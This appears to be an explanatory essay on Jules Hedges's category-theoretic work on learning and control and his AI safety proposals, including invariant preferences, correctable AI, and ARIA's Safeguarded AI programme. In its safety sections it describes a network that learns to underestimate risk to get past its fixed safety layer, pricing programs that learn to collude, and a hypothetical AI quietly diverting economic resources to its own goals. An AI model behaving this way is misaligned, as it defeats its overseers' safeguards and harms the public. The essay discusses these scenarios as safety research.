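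The value of one more step is an optic, with the agent's experience as its parameter, and it supplies the backward map of the model lens. Parametrised optics therefore occur at two nested levels. To repeat the whole process, the paper uses a construction from Hedges's 2024 CyberCat Institute post "Iteration with optics". The construction adds a starting state and a rule that turns the feedback from one round into the input for the next.

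The paper assumes that the same actions are available in every state, but in many real problems the available actions depend on the state. In the example, A offers two actions and B offers one, so a modeller would have to give B a dummy second action. Dependent optics should remove this restriction, but Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto call them "only partially understood". Dependent optics also require complicated mathematics, so *Compositional Active Inference I* (2021), a related work on systems that update beliefs, uses a form of lens instead.

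It had also not been proved that parametrised morphisms can always be placed side by side in the way the theory needs. The 2021 paper assumes a convenient special case, and the 2024 paper states the general result only as a belief. Hedges had also spent several years on a general theory of contexts but, according to a footnote, "has yet to find a compelling application outside of categorical cybernetics".

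### The 2025 thesis

Hedges supervised Rodríguez Sakamoto's doctoral thesis at Strathclyde, dated 27 October 2025, with Ghani as second supervisor. The thesis revises both joint papers and adds an entirely new chapter between them on control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines and other systems.

Its main problem is the linear quadratic regulator, in which the state changes linearly and the cost depends on the squares of the state and the control. For example, suppose x is the distance of a cart from its target and u is the push it receives. The next position is x + u, and each step costs x² + u². At the last step the best push is zero, so the remaining cost is x². One step earlier the best push is −x/2, and the lowest possible total is 1.5x². A step before that, the lowest total is 1.6x². The Riccati equation computes each coefficient of x² from the coefficient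 for the following step, much as value iteration does for A and B.

Rodríguez Sakamoto proves that an engineer can use this calculation to work out what each stretch of time does to the cost, then join the results, and get the same answer as for the whole period at once. This holds even if the system behaves differently at different times. The thesis also connects the regulator with the Kalman filter, a method for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements. Engineers have long known that the two problems mirror each other, and the thesis expresses this as a mapping between categories.

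Rodríguez Sakamoto accepts that the extra detail may make the approach less elegant to a category theorist, but wanted to show how to actually construct an optimal control.

### Is a shared description enough?

The main objection to this work is that a common language for known methods doesn't itself provide a better algorithm or a new prediction. The objection applies directly to the two joint papers, which redescribe textbook algorithms and report no experiment in which the new description helps an agent learn faster or more reliably.

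Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto call the range of algorithms that fit the framework "strong evidence that this approach is a natural one". The range is some evidence, but parametrised optics are flexible enough to fit a great deal. The result about choosing actions is more informative, because it shows that the framework excludes something.

Fitting a problem into the framework can also distort it. The 2022 paper models a saver with a random income. To stay within a convenient category of normally distributed quantities, the model has to allow a negative bank balance, which the original problem forbids.

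This line of work has also produced software. Zahn wrote an advanced implementation of reinforcement learning based on open games, and Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Zahn used it for "Robust algorithmic collusion" (2022). But the code was still closed-source in 2025, so outsiders cannot judge how much the category theory contributed.

Other researchers have shown that decomposing a decision problem can produce a working algorithm. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (2024) runs value iteration inside each component, then passes the value at its entrance back to the exit of the preceding component. It also stores results for reuse and has rules for when to stop. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto instead join successive moments in time, and they have no comparable procedure.

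The most practical work that cites them is *Recursive Reward Aggregation* by Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025). An agent might aim for the largest discounted reward, or for a high return relative to risk, instead of the discounted sum. Tang and colleagues derive learning rules for many such goals and test them, including on an investment portfolio. In the example, the rewards 1, 2 and 2 have a discounted sum of 2.5 and a discounted maximum of 1, the largest of 1, 1 and 0.5. The optic's backward pass then computes the larger of r and 0.5v instead of r + 0.5v.

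Tang and colleagues draw only modestly on Hedges, however. They cite the 2022 paper as earlier work on the recursive structure of discounted rewards, and credit Gavranović with inspiring their diagrams. Their derivation uses algebra fusion, a functional programming technique that merges two recursive calculations into one. They show that attention to recursive structure can lead to new learning rules, which they found without needing optics.

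*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (July 2026) describes categorical cybernetics as a "rapidly developing research programme". It says the categorical literature is, in principle, the natural mathematical home for its framework. But it presents the framework in elementary terms so that more researchers in control and reinforcement learning can follow it, and leaves a categorical version for later.

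The theory also still relies on older mathematics to guarantee that value iteration works. In the example, each update at least halves the largest error in the values, which falls from 4 to 2, then to 1 and 0.5. The standard proof relies on this shrinking distance between the current values and the correct ones. If optics themselves had a suitable notion of distance, the guarantee would follow from the general theory. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto did not know in 2022 whether this was possible, and the thesis lists the question as open three years later. The thesis also leaves open how to treat systems that change continuously, since joining one optic to the next always moves the system forward by a whole step.

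## What has Hedges proposed for making AI safe?

Hedges's published ideas about AI safety date mainly from 2023 and 2024 and are proposals rather than finished research. The most distinctive is to design a neural network so that certain preferences hold regardless of what it learns. Another is to simulate markets in which AI systems make the decisions. Both appeared on the CyberCat Institute's blog, so they may also reflect colleagues' views. In December 2025, the institute's *Categories* page listed no post on AI safety later than March 2024. Hedges and the engineer Michael Zargham also signed an undated proposal for updating AI systems as people's values change.

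### Preferences that training cannot change

Some neural networks have properties that no training can remove. A convolutional network, a common kind for images, slides the same small filter across the whole picture. Suppose the picture is a row of four pixels, and the filter adds a times each pixel to b times its right-hand neighbour. The row 0, 1, 0, 0 gives b, a, 0. Moving the bright pixel one place to the right gives 0, b, a. If the network keeps only the largest of the three numbers, its answer is the same for both rows, whatever values training gives a and b.

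Geometric deep learning designs networks around symmetries like this one. In early 2024 Gavranović, Paul Lessard, Andrew Dudzik and three colleagues generalised it in "Position: Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures". Shifting back always undoes a shift, but much of the structure in data, such as the grammar of a programming language, is not reversible in this way. The CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) explains that designers could now build such a grammar into a network almost mechanically. The position paper relies heavily on parametrised morphisms, so it was close to Hedges's own work.

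Some of the co-authors worked at Symbolica, a start-up, and others at DeepMind. Baez recounts that the investor Vinod Khosla liked the new direction and put another $30 million into Symbolica. The company hired several category theorists, including Ghani, but its founder still preferred an earlier approach and eventually fired some of them.

The institute wanted to do for preferences what these designs do for symmetries. It used "preferences" broadly, for any tendency to select actions that bring about some states of the world and avoid others, so even a thermostat has them. Invariant preferences are those fixed by a network's architecture, so that the designer can prove in advance that the trained system will act on them.

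The institute gave no construction, but one might look like this simple example. Suppose a network controls the flow of liquid into a factory's tank. For each valve setting, it predicts how full the tank will get and how much the factory will produce. A final layer, which training cannot alter, rejects every setting predicted to make the tank overflow and picks the most productive of the rest. If none is left, it closes the valve. Whatever the network learns, it will never choose a setting that it predicts will cause an overflow. Penalising overflows during training would make them rarer in the situations that came up in training, but would not provide such a proof.

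Other approaches to AI safety mostly involve supervising an existing system, interpreting what happens inside it or restricting what it can do. The institute wanted invariant preferences to be the first line of defence, with these methods as backup.

The project would have begun by studying how preferences, which actions optimise, relate to loss, which training reduces. The institute saw one link in softmax, a formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities. It turns scores of 2 and 0, for example, into 88% and 12%. Physicists use essentially the same formula, the Boltzmann distribution, for the chance of finding a system in a state with a given energy. The institute also suspected that preferences, which concern a network's outputs, would need coalgebras, whereas symmetries, which concern its inputs, need algebras. Roughly, an algebra describes how to combine parts into a whole,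 while a coalgebra describes how a system produces behaviour step by step.

### Where the guarantee stops

If the network predicts a level of 95 and the real level reaches 110, the tank overflows even though the proof is correct. The institute acknowledged that agents with fixed preferences "can only be as safe as the agent's internal model is accurate".

It also raised the concern that an agent might systematically deceive itself for long-term gain, as many people do. This could happen with the tank if training rewards production, because a network that predicts levels that are too low can use more productive settings. Training can therefore teach the network to underestimate the levels, and the last layer then lets dangerous settings through.

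The institute answered that researchers in reinforcement learning have long worked on learning accurate models of the world. A first step is to separate exploration, in which the agent learns how the world works, from exploitation, in which it pursues rewards. The tank's designers could train the predicted levels only against measured levels, so that production doesn't influence them. That would remove the incentive to underestimate, but the predictions could still be wrong in situations the network wasn't trained on, such as a blocked drain, which are where people most need a guarantee.

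*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* takes this separation much further. It proposes training an AI that only predicts and has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about, which makes it very unlikely to develop any preferences. Such a predictor might supply the accurate model that invariant preferences need.

The chosen preferences may also be wrong. Harm is harder to define than an overflow. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the dominant approach, which treats human values as preferences, and points out that nobody has a clear way to make "values" precise enough for a machine. The institute left such questions to the many people already working on them and offered only the missing link between their answers and the design of a network. This is a fair division of labour, but a mistake built into the architecture is harder to fix. An engineer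 can change a rule outside the network in an afternoon, whereas changing the architecture may mean retraining the system.

*Alignment from equivariance* proposes building moral consistency into the network's architecture instead. For example, the network's advice about an embezzler should not depend on whether the embezzler is named Ahmed or Colin. The essay acknowledges that it is not obvious how to impose even one such principle on a network. Consistency is also a weaker requirement than a preference, because a network can be consistent while giving everyone the same terrible advice.

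In March 2024 the institute had no funding for the project and was looking for some. It had added nothing to its AI safety category by the end of 2025, so the idea probably remained a proposal.

### Letting people correct a running system

In *AI of Theseus*, Zargham and Hedges start from the opposite concern. People's values change, so an institution that is very hard to change will eventually have to be replaced entirely. They argue that the same is true of an AI system, which also never has information about everything that matters to the people it affects.

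They describe the AI as a function F : Φ × X → Y, which is a parametrised morphism. An element φ of Φ is the current configuration, X contains the situations the AI meets and Y its decisions. Each person judges whether a decision was acceptable, often for reasons they can't put into words. A mechanism g then uses the collected judgements E to update the configuration:

φ⁺ = g(φ, E)

The difficulty is choosing g. For example, if an AI sets the temperature of a shared office and every complaint moves the target by a degree, two people who disagree will push it up and down all day, and anyone can manipulate it by complaining often. If the AI updates the target only once a month, everyone may be cold for weeks. If it follows the majority, the one person who is always cold never gets their way. Zargham and Hedges wanted to find mechanisms that stay stable and represent minorities. They planned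 to give the designers of institutions software for testing such mechanisms without learning control theory.

The two proposals are compatible if designers fix a few preferences permanently and let people revise the rest. Somebody would still have to decide which preferences are safe to fix.

### One AI behind many decisions

The CyberCat Institute's *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity*, from December 2023, addresses the problem that decisions that look independent can have a common source, either because firms buy their software from one vendor or because they all use a single model such as GPT-4. For example, a factory may ask two suppliers for quotes so that it can check one against the other, but the second quote is not much of a check if the same AI sets both prices.

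Suppose each of three firms has a 5% chance of badly misjudging demand in any month. If their mistakes are independent, all three go wrong together about once in 8,000 months. If they rely on one model that makes the same mistake for all of them, they go wrong together one month in 20. Such shared mistakes are dangerous in supply chains, which are already fragile. The institute points out that a modern product can contain hundreds of thousands of components from ten thousand suppliers, and that one missing five-dollar part can stop an assembly line.

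The institute's most specific evidence was about pricing. A widely cited 2020 paper had found that even simple Q-learning programs settle on prices above the Nash equilibrium. Suppose, for example, that two airlines face the prisoner's dilemma every month, with high fares as cooperation. An airline that undercuts the other earns 3 that month instead of 2. If the other responds with two months of low fares, the first airline earns 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 over three months, instead of the 6 it would have earned by keeping its fares high. Programs that learn to punish price cuts in this way can keep fares high without anyone telling them to collude.

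But the institute's researchers found that the effect depends heavily on how the programs learn, and that it disappears when each program trains independently in a simulated market. This research is probably "Robust algorithmic collusion" by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn. One plausible explanation is that programs that train together adapt to each other's habits. If a program that punishes for one month is paired with an unfamiliar one that punishes for two, each may respond to the other's punishment as if it were a new attack.

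This is partly reassuring, since it suggests that training pricing programs separately can prevent collusion. It also supports the institute's main argument, because whether the programs colluded depended on their origin. The institute mentioned "some evidence" that a shared supplier affects real markets and said regulators were investigating. In 2023, almost nothing was known about language models that set prices, and the institute expected them to be worse.

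The institute proposed using the open game engine to find out. The engine lets a modeller choose a different decision method for each player, and one version could already use a Q-learning program to make decisions. A language model could replace that program. A modeller could then run the same market twice, once with separately trained systems and once with copies of one system, and compare the prices. The institute wanted such results to inform AI regulation. It said its models were no more accurate than others but a hundred times faster and cheaper to build, though it gave no comparison to support the figure.

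The institute also considered an AI that controls many firms' decisions and has a goal nobody intended. Such an AI could collude with itself. The simplest result would be economic chaos. This would be terrible, but society could recover because the chaos would also wreck the institutions through which the AI acts. The institute thought it would be much worse if the AI quietly diverted resources to its own ends for years. Supply chains can hide a great deal, including the forced labour that persists in consumer electronics and the US government's purchases for the first nuclear weapons.

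The institute called this scenario hypothetical. It requires one system to control a large share of the economy while nobody checks its decisions against an independent source. Ordinary commercial software can cause the pricing problem without either condition.

### A plan for general intelligence

In February 2024, a month before the pitch for invariant preferences, Hedges outlined a way to build artificial general intelligence. The outline closes the CyberCat Institute's *Passive Inference is Compositional, Active Inference is Emergent* (2024), a write-up of a talk on joint work with Toby St Clere Smithe. (Hedges is evidently the author, because the post credits a paper to Smithe "with Dylan Braithwaite and me".)

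Most of the post is about Bayesian inference. Suppose half the patients at a clinic have flu. Of those with flu, 80% have a fever, as do 20% of the others. The clinic's thermometer is right 90% of the time. When it shows a fever, a doctor can work backwards one step at a time. The chance of a real fever is 90%. The chance of flu is 80% with a fever and 20% without, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Applying Bayes' rule to the whole chain at once gives the same answer.

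Write φ for the step from illness to fever, ψ for the step from fever to reading, and † for a step in reverse. Then

(φ ; ψ)† = ψ† ; φ†

where each reversed step also depends on what the doctor believed beforehand. Neural networks pass corrections back through their layers by a rule of the same shape. Hedges conjectured the Bayesian rule in 2019 and Smithe proved it a few months later, though Hedges says that a few people already knew it.

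Exact calculation is too slow for large problems, so a system has to learn to approximate the reversed steps. Hedges calls this passive inference when the forward steps, which make the predictions, stay fixed. The parts then converge to the right answer for the whole if the last part learns first. Hedges and Smithe conjecture that they also converge if all the parts learn at once.

In active inference the system learns its predictions too. Hedges and Smithe think the result then fails, and that the system may never reach true beliefs, even in an unchanging world. If the result does fail, the behaviour of the whole would no longer follow from that of the parts, and Hedges hopes that intelligence and creativity might then come from the parts' interaction. Hedges admits nobody knows how such a system would behave.

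The proposed system would also turn predictions into commands. If a system with an arm predicts "my arm will rise", the arm rises. Layers of such units would run from abstract plans down to movements and sensations, roughly as Hedges understands the brain's cortex to work. The system would learn by acting and observing the results. Hedges calls this approach "deep variational reinforcement learning" and considers it the only conceptually plausible route to general intelligence. None of Hedges's collaborators was as optimistic. Leading AI systems have since become far more capable by other methods, which weakens the claim that this is the only plausible route.

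*Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) develops the theory in another direction. It describes agents as controllers of their own models of the world, including agents that operate software or manage other agents.

Hedges's plan fits badly with invariant preferences. A guarantee based on fixed preferences needs an accurate model of the world, and Hedges expects that active inference may not produce one. Turning predictions into commands also combines learning about the world with acting on it, which the March post proposed to separate. In the tank example, one number would be both the forecast of the level and the target. The February post does not discuss safety. Passive inference would suit the safety proposal better, because with passive inference the parts can be expected to converge to true beliefs. Hedges planned to build prototypes of passive inference first.

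### Beside the Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, the British programme that funded GLAIVE, also set out to prove that AI systems are safe. Its director is David "Davidad" Dalrymple, who wrote "Dioptics". Baez reported in February 2025 that the programme's original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA planned for people, and later AI systems, to write a formal model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what must not happen. A proof certificate would then show that a controller meets the specification in that model, and a computer could check the certificate quickly. For the tank, engineers would describe the pipes and the drain mathematically and require that the level never pass 100.

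Both approaches depend on a model of the world, and the March 2024 post favors a model that the AI learns. It describes building one by hand as "an absolutely monumental task" and forms of reinforcement learning with provable accuracy as more promising. A learned model can cover far more of the world than a hand-built one, but it is harder for engineers to check. The institute argued that invariant preferences would be necessary in either case.

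ARIA's list of theory teams includes many of Hedges's collaborators, but not Hedges. Capucci led one project and worked on another with Atkey. Rischel worked with Sobociński, Di Lavore was on a team at Oxford, and Videla and Braithwaite were on GLAIVE's team. The programme therefore drew on the community around categorical cybernetics, but its plan did not include Hedges's own safety proposal.

Its aim has since changed. ARIA had planned to give a non-profit organisation £18 million for the machine learning part, but cancelled that part in what it called a "strategic pivot". *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog Azimuth, reports that by November 2025 Dalrymple had separated all but a few of the theory teams from the main project and left them free to pursue their own ideas. The remaining teams would focus on software for programming with categories, a general theory of how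 to build systems from parts, and example applications. Capucci was among those due to write a 300-page account of the whole approach by September 2026.

By that month, ARIA's *Funded projects* described the aim as using "fleets of AI agents" to model and verify critical systems, and funding was open for cybersecurity work. The programme now concentrates on using AI to secure other systems, whereas invariant preferences were meant to make the AI itself safe. The new aim also weakens the institute's objection to hand-built models. If AI agents can write most of a formal model, the task is much less monumental, although people still have to check that the model matches the world.
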